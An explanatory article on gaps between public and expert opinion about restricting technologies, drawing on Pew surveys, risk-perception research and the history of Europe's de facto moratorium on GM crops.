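# When the public wanted to restrict a technology more than its experts did

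## What counts as the public wanting more restriction than experts?

Governments sometimes restrict a technology because much of the public wants limits on it, even though most scientists consider it acceptable. The best-known example is food from genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (Funk and Rainie, 2015), a Pew Research Center report, found that 88% of the American scientists surveyed in 2014 said GM food is generally safe to eat. Among American adults, 37% said so and 57% called it unsafe. An expert–public gap is the difference between the share of experts and the share of the public who hold a given view, on the same or a closely matched question. The gap on GM food was 51 points, the largest among the thirteen subjects the report compared.

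Pew telephoned a representative sample of 2,002 adults in August 2014. Over the following weeks, 3,748 US members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal *Science*, filled in an online questionnaire. The margin of error is about three points either way for the public and under two for the scientists. Chance cannot explain a gap of 51 points, though it might explain much of the four-point gap over whether the space station was a good investment.

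The two surveys asked about GM food in the same words, according to the questionnaires, which Pew Research Center (2015) printed in full. But the telephone interviewers who surveyed the public first read out a sentence saying that scientists can alter crops and farm animals for faster growth or resistance to pests, and the scientists' questionnaire had no such introduction. Nonresponse among the scientists is a bigger worry, since only 18.8% of the 19,984 AAAS members Pew invited took part. Members annoyed by public fear of GM food may well be more likely to reply than those with no view, and Pew's weighting, which adjusts for things like membership category and email access, would not correct for that.

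The scientists surveyed were members of the AAAS, which anyone can join. About half of those who replied worked in biology or medicine and 23% had retired; the survey did not single out people who study the safety of GM crops. Pew Research Center's *An Elaboration of AAAS Scientists' Views* (2015) reports that 90% of working scientists with doctorates called GM food safe, as did 91% of those who had also won a recent research grant and 92% of working biomedical scientists with doctorates. A stricter definition of "scientist" therefore widens the gap with the public slightly. This is only partly reassuring, because the narrower groups make up much of the full sample, which limits how far the figures could differ. Pew also warned that a biomedical scientist may have no special knowledge of GM food.

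On other subjects the choice of experts changes the answer a good deal. Among all AAAS members, 65% favoured building more nuclear power plants, compared with 79% of the physicists. Fracking, which forces water and chemicals into rock to release oil and gas, had the support of 53% of the engineers but 25% of the biomedical scientists, so what "experts" think of it depends mostly on which experts are asked. On climate change, 87% of AAAS members held human activity responsible for warming. PBS, the American public broadcaster, had to explain to its audience that this was lower than the familiar 97% because Pew had asked scientists of every discipline.

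### From a label to a ban

Whether a food is safe to eat and whether the law should restrict it are separate questions. Someone can think GM food is harmless and still want it labelled, or think it is harmful and still want to leave the choice to shoppers. Restriction, in the broad sense, includes any legal limit on a technology. Compulsory labelling is the mildest form. Licensing goes further, since a regulator must approve each product or plant before anyone may sell or build it. A moratorium halts the technology for what is meant to be a limited time, whereas a ban has no end date. A moratorium can also be *de facto*, when approvals stop although no law says they must.

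How many people want "restriction" depends heavily on which kind a pollster offers them. *Willingness to Pay for Enhanced Mandatory Labelling of Genetically Modified Soybean Oil* cites a study in which more than 80% of American consumers supported compulsory labels on GM products. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) found that 64% of a US sample opposed genetic modification of food, and that 45% of the whole sample wanted the law to prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits. The surveys used different samples and wording, so the comparison is rough, but someone could honestly cite either 80% or 45% as the measure of public demand for restriction.

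*Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, one of the European Commission's Eurobarometer opinion surveys, described synthetic biology (the design and construction of organisms with new properties) to people and asked on what terms they would approve it. Seventeen per cent would not approve it under any circumstances, 21% would approve it only in very special circumstances, 36% would approve it if strict laws regulated it, and 3% would approve it without special laws. The share wanting restriction is therefore 17% if only an outright ban counts, but 74% if every wish for special limits counts.

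Only 17% of Europeans had heard of synthetic biology before the interviewer described it, so many formed their opinion during the interview. By contrast, 58% had already talked about GM food or looked for information on it. Political scientists call this aspect of opinion salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with others, as distinct from which side they take. A poll that records only which side people take can make a passing reaction look like a settled demand for restriction.

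### Gaps in both directions

Apart from GM food, Pew's list does not support the idea that scientists are relaxed about technology and the public is nervous.

| Subject (US, 2014) | AAAS members | US adults | Warier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food is safe to eat | 88% | 37% | Public |
| Favour using animals in research | 89% | 47% | Public |
| Food grown with pesticides is safe to eat | 68% | 28% | Public |
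| Favour more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% | Public |
| Favour more fracking | 31% | 39% | Scientists |
| Favour more offshore oil and gas drilling | 32% | 52% | Scientists |

On drilling, scientists are the ones who favor more restriction, by the same 20 points that separate the two groups on nuclear power. On childhood vaccination, more scientists than lay people trust the technology, and more of them also think vaccination should be compulsory (86% of AAAS members, against 68% of the public). People who are wary of a technology usually want more regulation of it, but the vaccination figures show that a more trusting group can also want more regulation.

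People's views of a technique also depend on its use. In Pew Research Center's chapter on the individual issues, 68% of the public favoured wider use of genetically engineered plants to make a substitute for petrol, only ten points below the figure for scientists. Many of those respondents must also have said that GM food is unsafe, so their objection was to eating GM plants.

Some gaps also change quickly. In ABC News polls, 35% of Americans called GM food safe in July 2001 and 46% did in July 2003. By 2014 the share had fallen back to 37%, though the question was worded slightly differently. Opinion on nuclear power has shifted further. Bisconti (2026), in *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, reported that 77% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in May 2026, equal to the record. That figure is not directly comparable with Pew's 45%, because her firm specialises in polling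 on nuclear energy and it is easier to favour the energy source than new plants. Even so, there has very probably been a large shift.

Other gaps have hardly moved. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that 48% of Americans now attribute warming mostly to human activity, compared with 50% in 2014. GM food also remained unpopular well beyond the United States. Genetic Literacy Project's *Trust in scientists high globally, Pew survey finds* (2020), an article on a website friendly to biotechnology, cites a Pew survey in which a median of 13% across the countries surveyed called GM food safe.

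### The public, experts and elites

Arguments about these disputes often conflate experts, elites and the general public. Experts are people with professional knowledge of a technology or its risks. Elites are people with direct influence on policy, such as ministers, legislators, officials and company leaders, and most of them are not experts. The general public is everyone else and, like the AAAS, it is not uniform. Fischhoff and Fischhoff (2001) use the plural in the title *Publics’ Opinions About Biotechnologies* for that reason, and warn that any general statement about public perceptions risks oversimplifying both the people and the technology. Pew found that 47% of American men but 28% of women thought GM food safe. College graduates split almost evenly, 49% to 47%, closer to the rest of the public than to the scientists.

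The most damaging mistake is to treat experts and elites as the same group, because every law that scientists dislike then counts as a victory for the public. Scientists do not think they run regulation. In a Pew survey, only 46% of AAAS members said that the best science guides food safety rules always or most of the time, and only 15% said so of land use rules. A government can depart from expert advice to protect an industry, please a coalition partner or settle a trade quarrel, without any pressure from voters. To show that the public drove a restriction, one has to show that the public wanted it and that the people in power acted for that reason.

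People in power can also be wrong about what the public wants. For *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2002) ran 55 focus groups with ordinary citizens in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 1998 and 2000, and compared them with interviews with officials, companies and campaigners involved in the dispute over GM crops. Many of these professionals believed that the public demanded zero risk. The citizens in the focus groups did not. They took it for granted that science could not foresee everything, and were bothered by institutions that denied it. Focus groups cannot show what share of a population holds a view, but these suggest that a minister who says he is giving the public what it wants may be mistaken about what that is.

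### Facts, values and who should decide

An expert–public gap can be a disagreement over facts, over values or over authority, and a poll on a single question seldom reveals which.

The dispute over whether GM food is safe to eat is partly about how much anyone knows. If the scientists are right, the worried majority is mistaken about what the food does to the body. But 67% of the American public also told Pew that scientists do not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops, and the scientists' own confidence will not settle the dispute for people who think this.

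Animal research is closer to a pure dispute over values. A biologist and an opponent of animal experiments can agree on everything that happens to the mouse and on the medical benefit but still disagree about whether the experiment is morally right, so more data would not settle their dispute.

Most real disputes mix the two, and researchers argue about the proportions. Scott and colleagues (2016) took their 45% as a sign that much of the opposition to GM food is moral and does not depend on the consequences. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) repeated the exercise with 1,599 people in three countries, and reports that 81.3% of opponents in the United States, 87.4% in Germany and 93.1% in France would prohibit it regardless of risks and benefits. *No Absolutism Here* (2016), a critical reanalysis of the 2016 data, found that the harm people expected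 from GM food explained 30 times more of the variation in these "absolute" opponents' moral judgements than disgust did. If the critics are right, people who say "regardless of the risks" still have the risks in mind, because they are convinced that the risks exist. On the evidence so far, it seems fair to treat the answers as a measure of how firmly people object, and to be cautious about reading them as proof that no fact could change their minds.

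Scientists make value judgements too. In *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, Elliott and Resnik (2014) point out that scientists in the European dispute over hormone-disrupting chemicals had to make such judgements about what standard of evidence to require. Calling something "safe" involves the same kind of judgement, because toxicology alone cannot determine how many years of data are enough.

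The remaining kind of disagreement is about who should decide. Respondents to the 2010 Eurobarometer chose whether experts or the public should have the main say over cloning animals for food, and whether scientific evidence or moral considerations should weigh most. Among EU respondents with an opinion, 41% wanted experts to decide based on the evidence and 33% wanted the public to decide on moral grounds. Another 17% wanted experts to decide on moral grounds, and 9% wanted the public to decide based on the evidence. The share who wanted the public to decide on moral grounds varied widely between countries; it was 55% in Austria and 20% in Spain.

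Americans are similarly divided. Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists*, surveyed 7,066 adults in the autumn of 2025. Asked whether public opinion should play an important role in policy on scientific issues, 49% said yes, while 51% said no because such issues are too complex for the average person. Only 34% agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public. Most still have confidence in scientists. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in October 2025, 28% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in them and another 49% had a fair amount. Many people evidently trust scientists to find things out but don't want them to have the final say.

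### The main cases, and the ones nobody remembers

The disputes over GM crops, nuclear power and human cloning have lasted long enough, and produced enough survey evidence and law, to show what happens when a public wants tighter limits than the experts do. In Europe, opposition to GM crops led to a *de facto* moratorium around 2000 and later to national bans. Nuclear power lost referendums or long political fights in several countries, including Austria, Italy and Germany, although many physicists and engineers supported it. Human cloning is a useful comparison because scientists and the public partly agreed. Most of both groups opposed reproductive cloning, which creates a cloned embryo in order to bring about a birth, but many biologists defended research cloning, which creates one to obtain cells for study or treatment. Factual questions about safety were prominent in the disputes over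 GM crops and nuclear power, while the moral status of the embryo was prominent in the dispute over cloning. These differences matter when drawing lessons for artificial intelligence (AI), where the argument over limits is recent and most of the law is still unwritten.

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember them for the restrictions that somebody won. Anyone who studied only them would conclude that a determined public usually gets its way. Pew's list includes counterexamples. Half of American adults opposed using animals in research, and 69% thought food grown with pesticides was unsafe. The gaps between the public and scientists on these questions were 42 and 40 points, yet both practices remained legal and routine. The widest gap was over GM food, which also stayed on sale in the United States.

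## Why do the public and experts judge the same technology differently?

In the 1970s psychologists in Oregon began to study why people accept some dangerous things and fight others that kill far fewer. Cars kill many more people each year than nuclear power stations, for example, but the power stations often feel more dangerous. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands a list of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged how risky each item was and others how beneficial. Everyone then said how much safer it ought to be and scored it from one to seven on nine qualities: whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or years later, how well the people at risk understand it, how well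 scientists understand it, whether skill or care can prevent harm, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

The scores were correlated. For instance, people usually thought that the hazards they considered new were also poorly understood. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated measurements, reduced the nine qualities to two, which accounted for 80% of the variation in the average scores. Psychologists now call them dread and unfamiliarity. By the time Slovic's *Perception of risk* appeared in *Science* in 1987, a dreaded hazard was one that people saw as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, with benefits that went to one group and risks to another. An unfamiliar hazard was new, invisible, slow to do harm and poorly understood by science. Hundreds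 of later studies, on subjects from bird flu to GM food, cite this approach, known as the psychometric model.

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked experts and lay people to rate the risk of the 30 items, giving the least risky a 10 and scoring the others in proportion. League members and college students ranked nuclear power riskiest. Members of the Active Club, a service club, ranked it eighth, and the 15 experts ranked it about 20th. But the experts rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did.

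The researchers could find technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the researchers concluded that the experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. The correlation for the lay groups was between 0.50 and 0.62. Lay ratings were much more closely related to dread, the chance that a mishap would kill, and the number of deaths people expected in an ordinary year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' ratings.

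The possibility of a disastrous year mattered most for nuclear power. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any given year.

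The public and experts disagree partly about facts and partly about what "risk" means. An accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years kills one person a year on average, so by the experts' measure it is less risky than a sport that kills two people a year. Someone who thinks the sudden loss of a town is worse than the same number of scattered deaths will disagree, but not because of a mistake in arithmetic.

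The experts' figure for nuclear power also deserves less confidence than their figure for cars, because officials count road deaths, whereas deaths from reactor accidents had to be estimated with models. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites an official review of the Reactor Safety Study. The reviewers were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but they could not tell by how much.

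### How different are experts?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. Their main criticism is that no study had matched its experts with its lay sample on age, sex, education and social class, all of which affect how risky things look to people. In a later Dutch study of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000, 93% of the experts were men, compared with 63% of the lay group, and 88% were highly educated, compared with 41%.

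Differences in sex and education between scientists and the public may explain part of the gap on GM food, but not all of it. In Pew's American data, men were ten points more likely than the public as a whole to call GM food safe, and college graduates were twelve points more likely. If the two effects added up, a lay sample of only male graduates would be about 22 points closer to the scientists, which would still leave more than half of the 51-point gap.

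Rowe and Wright have a stronger case on accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, knew of only one earlier study that had checked experts' estimates of the size of risks against real death rates, and it had used 15 experts of mixed backgrounds. They compared insurance underwriters with university students and found that both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood, with the underwriters modestly better.

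Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, tried to answer the criticism with a matched comparison. They recruited 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees, all Turkish men from the same military academy and aviation school. The experienced pilots averaged 2,412 flying hours and the trainees 55. Each man rated 13 kinds of incident, such as a bird strike or a loss of power, from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with how often each kind had happened. The correlation was 0.29 for the experienced pilots and about zero (−0.04) for the trainees, so expertise helped, but not by much. The experienced pilots also gave higher ratings to incidents they thought likely to injure or kill, even when the frequency was the same, so these experts did not equate risk with frequency either. Age is a possible confounder, since the experienced pilots were about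 eleven years older, and trainee pilots do not represent the general public well.

When experts differ sharply from the public, it is often about their own field. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that experts perceive risk much as everyone else does, but rate it drastically lower when they are responsible for managing the hazard. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a 1994 Swedish example in which specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every nuclear hazard low, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, as high as the public did. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012) reports that most radiation experts consider radon and medical X-rays riskier than the public does. The two accounts differ on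 radon, but in both, experts do not rate all radiation risks lower than the public does.

Experts may worry less than the public because knowledge of a field reassures people, because calm people choose to enter it, or because those who work in it have an interest in defending it. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found that toxicologists in industry, universities and government differed in their views from one another as well as from the public. Their training was presumably similar, so their employers, or whatever led them to those employers, probably influenced their views.

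### Fear of a hazard and the wish to limit it

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans in August 2013. The order of the 30 risks had hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.83), and nuclear power ranked second, behind handguns. Dread and unfamiliarity again emerged as factors, but less familiar hazards got lower risk ratings, because several of the most feared items, such as handguns and smoking, were familiar to everyone.

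Their results also weaken the link between fear and support for restriction. In 1978, participants wanted larger risk reductions for things they considered riskier. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest but, on average, accepted the current level of risk. They wanted cars to be five to eight times safer and nuclear power about two and a half times safer. With 75 participants these multiples are rough, but they suggest that people's fears are a poor guide to what they want the law to do.

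Sjöberg's wider objection to the psychometric model is that it leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. This is compatible with the 2013 study, in which the nine qualities explained 82% of the variation between the average scores of 30 hazards. Averaging removes the differences between people, so the result does not explain why one neighbour opposes GM food and another buys it. Visschers and Siegrist (2018) separate two questions. The psychometric work explains why some hazards worry people more than others, while knowledge, perceived benefits, trust, values and fairness may explain why some people worry more than others.

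### The deficit model

The simplest of these explanations is that worried people do not know enough. Social scientists call this the deficit model, and it implies that clear information from experts will close the gap. It has long been popular among engineers and officials. Slovic and colleagues quote the opinion analyst Pokorny, who wrote in 1977 that lack of knowledge was the main obstacle to a sophisticated judgment of nuclear power, and that only careful education would show people the real choices. Kosovac (2022) notes that many specialists in risk communication now strongly criticise the approach.

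Some evidence does support the model. Students and League members estimated how many Americans died from each of 41 causes. They knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare, but they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought murder killed as many people as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and newspapers reported far more murders than strokes.

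Fernbach and colleagues (2019), three of whom had also carried out the 2016 study of absolute moral opposition, tested a representative sample of American adults on science and genetics and asked how well they thought they understood GM food. People with more extreme opposition scored lower on the test but rated their own understanding higher. The pattern recurred in samples from the United States, France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change. The study is correlational, and it is mostly about the extreme end of the scale. Its findings also make the deficit model harder to put into practice, because the people who know the least are the least likely to think they need to learn more.

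Slovic and colleagues disputed the model, arguing that there were few settled facts about nuclear power to teach. Experts can also be as overconfident as lay people once they go beyond their data. Seven internationally known engineers estimated the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. Information meant to reassure people can also alarm them. An engineer who lists the ways radioactive waste might escape from a salt bed, to show how unlikely each one is, may leave the audience thinking they had never realised so much could go wrong. People also interpret new evidence to fit their existing beliefs. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, some concluded that a meltdown could happen and others that the safety systems worked.

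The European surveys are even stronger evidence against the deficit model. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, the European Commission found that the people who had engaged most with GM food, by talking about it or looking for information, were the most worried about it, and that most science graduates did not support it. Worried people may look for more information, so the survey cannot show that information caused the worry. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the worried people are those who have never looked into GM food. Defenders of the model could reply that science graduates, such as physicists, may lack the relevant knowledge of plant genetics, but a public information campaign is unlikely to supply that knowledge.

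Ignorance probably explains a good deal about the most extreme opponents and a modest part of the gap as a whole.

### Benefits and trust

Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, used a 1999 Eurobarometer survey of 16,082 people to show how much public attitudes depend on what a technology is for. Respondents said whether each of seven applications was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Of the sixteen possible combinations of yes and no answers, only three were common.

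| Application (EU, 1999) | Support, see no risk | Support despite risk | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing for disease | 51% | 41% | 8% |
| Medicines from modified bacteria | 40% | 47% | 13% |
| GM crops | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| GM food | 22% | 25% | 53% |

Nearly half the respondents in the table thought medicines made with modified bacteria were risky but supported them anyway. Hardly anyone called an application useful and morally acceptable but opposed it because it was risky. Gaskell concluded that usefulness is a precondition for support, and that the first GM foods failed because shoppers could not see what they gained from them. Pest-resistant maize mainly benefits farmers and seed companies.

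The percentages leave out everyone who skipped a question or answered in some other combination. For GM food that was more than half the sample, so outright opponents made up 24% of all respondents. The survey also asked all four questions at once, so it cannot show whether people opposed GM food because they thought it useless or called it useless to express a dislike they had for some other reason.

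Distrust of regulators was a plausible cause of the gap between public and expert opinion in 1990s Europe. Europeans had just lived through BSE, or "mad cow disease", and a scandal over contaminated blood. Gaskell describes a public that suspected governments of promoting biotechnology while claiming to regulate it, and that no longer knew which scientists were independent. When British supermarkets removed GM ingredients, some shoppers in his focus groups took it as proof that they had been eating something unsafe without being told.

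By 2010, however, the European Commission reported that this crisis of confidence no longer dominated public attitudes. Opponents of GM food still outnumbered supporters three to one, and no country had a majority in favour. If distrust had been the main reason for opposition, opposition should have weakened. People gave safety as their first reason and the lack of benefit as their second. Siegrist (2019), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, notes that researchers often dispute how important trust is, and that it matters which form of trust people rely on. Sjöberg thinks trust in the people who run a technology has only a marginal influence, and that trust in the science behind it has more. That would help to explain the European result, because people can believe that a food regulator is honest and still doubt that anyone knows the long-term effects.

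### Identity and morality

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed that people take their views of risk from the groups they belong to, an account he calls cultural cognition. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but it can affect their standing among friends and colleagues, so it makes sense for them to agree with their group. In a 2012 study of 1,540 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that the people best at science and arithmetic were the most divided over climate change. Greater ability went with more concern among people who valued equality and community, and with less concern among those who valued hierarchy and individual freedom.

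This is a strong reason to doubt that information alone settles disputes that already divide rival groups, but it explains little about GM food, because, as Kahan has pointed out, American opinion on GM food does not divide along political lines. Nuclear power fits his account better, since one political side in several countries took it up as a cause.

Moral objection is a more plausible explanation in the case of GM food. In the 2016 survey by Scott and colleagues, about seven in ten American opponents said they wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These "absolutists" were more easily disgusted than other people, and disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers controlled for how people weighed the risks and benefits. Critics replied that expected harm mattered far more than disgust, but this doesn't show how many absolutists would keep their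 view if the risks and benefits changed. The 2025 survey can't show this either, because it asked the same question again. A better test would vary the risks and benefits presented to people and see whether they changed their minds.

The 2010 Eurobarometer came close to such a test by asking about two apples, both altered to resist disease. One contained genes from another species, and 33% of Europeans supported it. The other contained only genes from apples or plants that breeders could cross with apples, a technique called cisgenics, and 55% supported it, with majorities in 24 countries. The benefit was the same, so the source of the gene made a 22-point difference. Many people, then, objected to mixing species and not to laboratory modification itself. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, calls this kind of concern "Tampering with Nature" and argues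 that accounts based on dread and trust leave it out.

Even so, people who think something is unnatural do not always oppose it. In the 1999 survey, 90% of opponents of GM food said it threatened the natural order, but so did half of its untroubled supporters.

### What would make opposition fade?

The explanations predict different things, and the differences matter to anyone who has to guess whether a restriction will keep its public support.

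| If opposition comes from | Accurate information | A clear benefit to users | Years of safe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Reduces it | Little effect | Reduces it if people notice |
| Dread of disaster | Little effect, or makes it worse | Some effect | Slow effect, which one accident can undo |
| Lack of benefit | Little effect | Reduces it | Little effect |
| Distrust | Depends on who provides it | Some effect | Reduces it if regulators behave well |
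| Group identity | Can harden it | Depends on the group | Little effect unless the group changes its mind |
| Moral objection | Little effect | Little effect on true absolutists | Little effect |

The evidence on how time changes public judgment is mixed. Between 1978 and 2013 nuclear power went from one of the least familiar of the 30 hazards to the tenth most familiar, as the familiarity explanation would predict, but people still rated it extremely catastrophic (5.97 on the seven-point scale). American support for nuclear energy has nevertheless climbed, and Bisconti reported it at 77% in 2026. Nobody seems to have asked the same questions about dread since 2013, but if dread has stayed as high, then people can come to accept a technology they still fear, perhaps because they see more use for it.

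Restriction may reduce fear. Pesticides and spray cans both became more familiar to the public over the same period, and Fox-Glassman and Weber speculate that stricter rules contributed. An American law of 1996 tightened limits on pesticides, and an international agreement of 1987 led to controls on the gases in spray cans that damaged the ozone layer. If they are right, a law that eases public worry may also remove the pressure that keeps the law in place. Vaccination, by contrast, became safer and more effective after 1978, but by 2013 people rated it as more dreaded and less familiar than earlier respondents had.

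## How did European opposition to GM crops become law, and how long did the law last?

A 1990 EU directive required companies to get approval before releasing a GM organism, years before most Europeans had an opinion about GM crops. A company applied in one country, and if other governments objected, the case went to a committee of national officials and then to ministers. If the ministers could not agree, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve the crop itself. Few people outside the industry and the environmental movement paid attention. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled tins of paste made from GM tomatoes, which sold well.

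The quiet began to end in March 1996, when the British government, which had told people for years that beef was safe, announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. In April the Commission approved imports of soya that the American company Monsanto had genetically modified to survive its weedkiller, and the first shipments arrived that autumn. Many processed foods contain soya, and American exporters had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, so food companies could not easily avoid them. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dolly had nothing to do with crops, but the news put genetic engineering on front pages across Europe.

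Governments and the Commission first clashed over maize. In January 1997 the Commission approved an insect-resistant variety for cultivation, although only one of the fifteen member states, France, supported it. Austria banned the maize in February and Luxembourg in March, using a clause that let a country suspend an approved product if it had reason to think the product was dangerous. In April 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food, GM crops and patents on living things.

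Eurobarometer surveys tracked opinion through these years. The table shows the share of respondents with an opinion who agreed that GM food should be encouraged, using figures the European Commission published in 2010.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| Netherlands | 59% | 53% | 52% | 27% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
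| Italy | 51% | 42% | 35% | 42% | 24% |
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 29% | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Denmark | 33% | 33% | 35% | 31% | 32% |
| Austria | 22% | 26% | 33% | 24% | 23% |

Between 1996 and 1999, support fell by 28 points in Greece and by 15 in Britain, France and Luxembourg. The fall looks steeper among people whose answers on usefulness, risk, morality and encouragement formed one of the common patterns of support or opposition. The support figures for this group in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) imply that opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 53% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

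BSE, the soya and Dolly probably sped up a decline in confidence in biotechnology that was already under way, and gave campaigners something concrete to campaign against. The 1996 survey took place in the autumn, months after the BSE announcement, so the starting figures already reflected that first shock. On an index where a positive score means more optimists than pessimists, Britain fell from 53 in 1991 to 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999, and Greece fell from 70 to 22 to −33. Austria, the first of these countries to ban the maize, already had the lowest support in the table in 1996.

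### A halt that no law ordered

Supermarkets acted before the EU as a whole did. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and by the middle of 1999 most of the big British supermarkets had followed. Meanwhile, France and Greece banned GM oilseed rape that the EU had already approved.

In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. A decision then needed 62 of the ministers' 87 votes, and the five held 30, enough to block any decision. Seven other governments made a milder declaration in favour of caution. The Commission could still have approved crops on its own authority, as it had with the maize, but after the reaction to that decision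 it did not try. It had last approved a GM product in October 1998 and did not approve another until May 2004. No statute imposed this *de facto* moratorium, which lasted about five and a half years.

Public opposition rose before ministers acted, as one would expect if voters were driving policy, but the countries that declared the halt were not simply the most hostile ones. In 1999, support for GM food was 42% in both Italy and Germany, yet Italy was one of the five that declared the halt, while Germany signed the milder text. Austria also signed the milder text, although support there was only 26%. Green politicians ran the environment ministries in France and Italy, and they would have wanted limits whatever the polls showed. Public opinion made the moratorium possible and popular, but it happened because a few sympathetic ministers held office in a system where five governments could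 impose a halt.

The laws that ended the moratorium were stricter than those before it. Two regulations of September 2003, which applied from April 2004, required companies to submit each GM food or feed to the new European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for a risk assessment. An authorisation lasted ten years. Producers had to label any product of a GM crop, even refined oil with no detectable trace of altered DNA, unless the GM content was accidental and below 0.9%. Every firm in the supply chain had to pass on a written record and keep it for five years. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed needed no label.

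The new regime did not win people over. Support had recovered a little in several countries during the moratorium. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003), in *Climate change for biotechnology?*, saw British opposition easing after 1999 and thought the public was still open to persuasion. By 2005, with the new regime in force, support had dropped again, by nearly half in the Netherlands. The researchers who ran the 2005 survey concluded that new rules had done little to calm people. In that survey, 56% said they would buy GM food if it were healthier and 51% if it carried less pesticide residue, but only 44% if the relevant authorities had approved it. Optimism about biotechnology in general, by contrast, was back at its 1991 level, and Europeans had come to accept gene technology in medicine and industry but not in food.

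### What scientists could settle and what they couldn't

The scientific bodies that studied the crops mostly agreed on whether they were safe to eat. EFSA assessed applications one by one and repeatedly found no scientific grounds for the national bans. In 2010 the Commission reviewed 25 years of EU-funded research, covering more than 130 projects and over 500 research groups, and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 a committee of the American National Academies of Sciences reached much the same view of the crops then on the market. The committee compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little because of public resistance. A serious harm might have appeared as a difference in these trends, but the committee found no difference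 that it could attribute to GM food.

Comparisons of whole populations can miss small or slow effects, and around 300 scientists signed a statement in 2013 denying a consensus on safety. No major national academy supported their position. Many Europeans thought GM food was unsafe, a factual belief that the best available evidence did not support.

Other parts of the dispute were about matters such as farming practice, not toxicity, and there the experts' training gave them much less authority. Between 2000 and 2002, researchers working for the British government compared herbicide-tolerant GM crops with conventional ones on farms across the country. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and weed seeds, and fewer of some insects. GM maize fields had more, partly because farmers were spraying the conventional maize with a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw. The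 science was good, but ecologists had no special standing to say how many weeds a country should give up for easier farming. Ministers weighed the results alongside a national public debate.

Seed companies patent GM varieties, and a few large firms own most of the patents. Economists can estimate how this affects seed prices, but whether a country should accept more dependence on those firms in return for cheaper maize is also a political choice. Labelling is a political choice too, because shoppers may want to know how a food was produced even if toxicologists find that the method makes no difference to their health.

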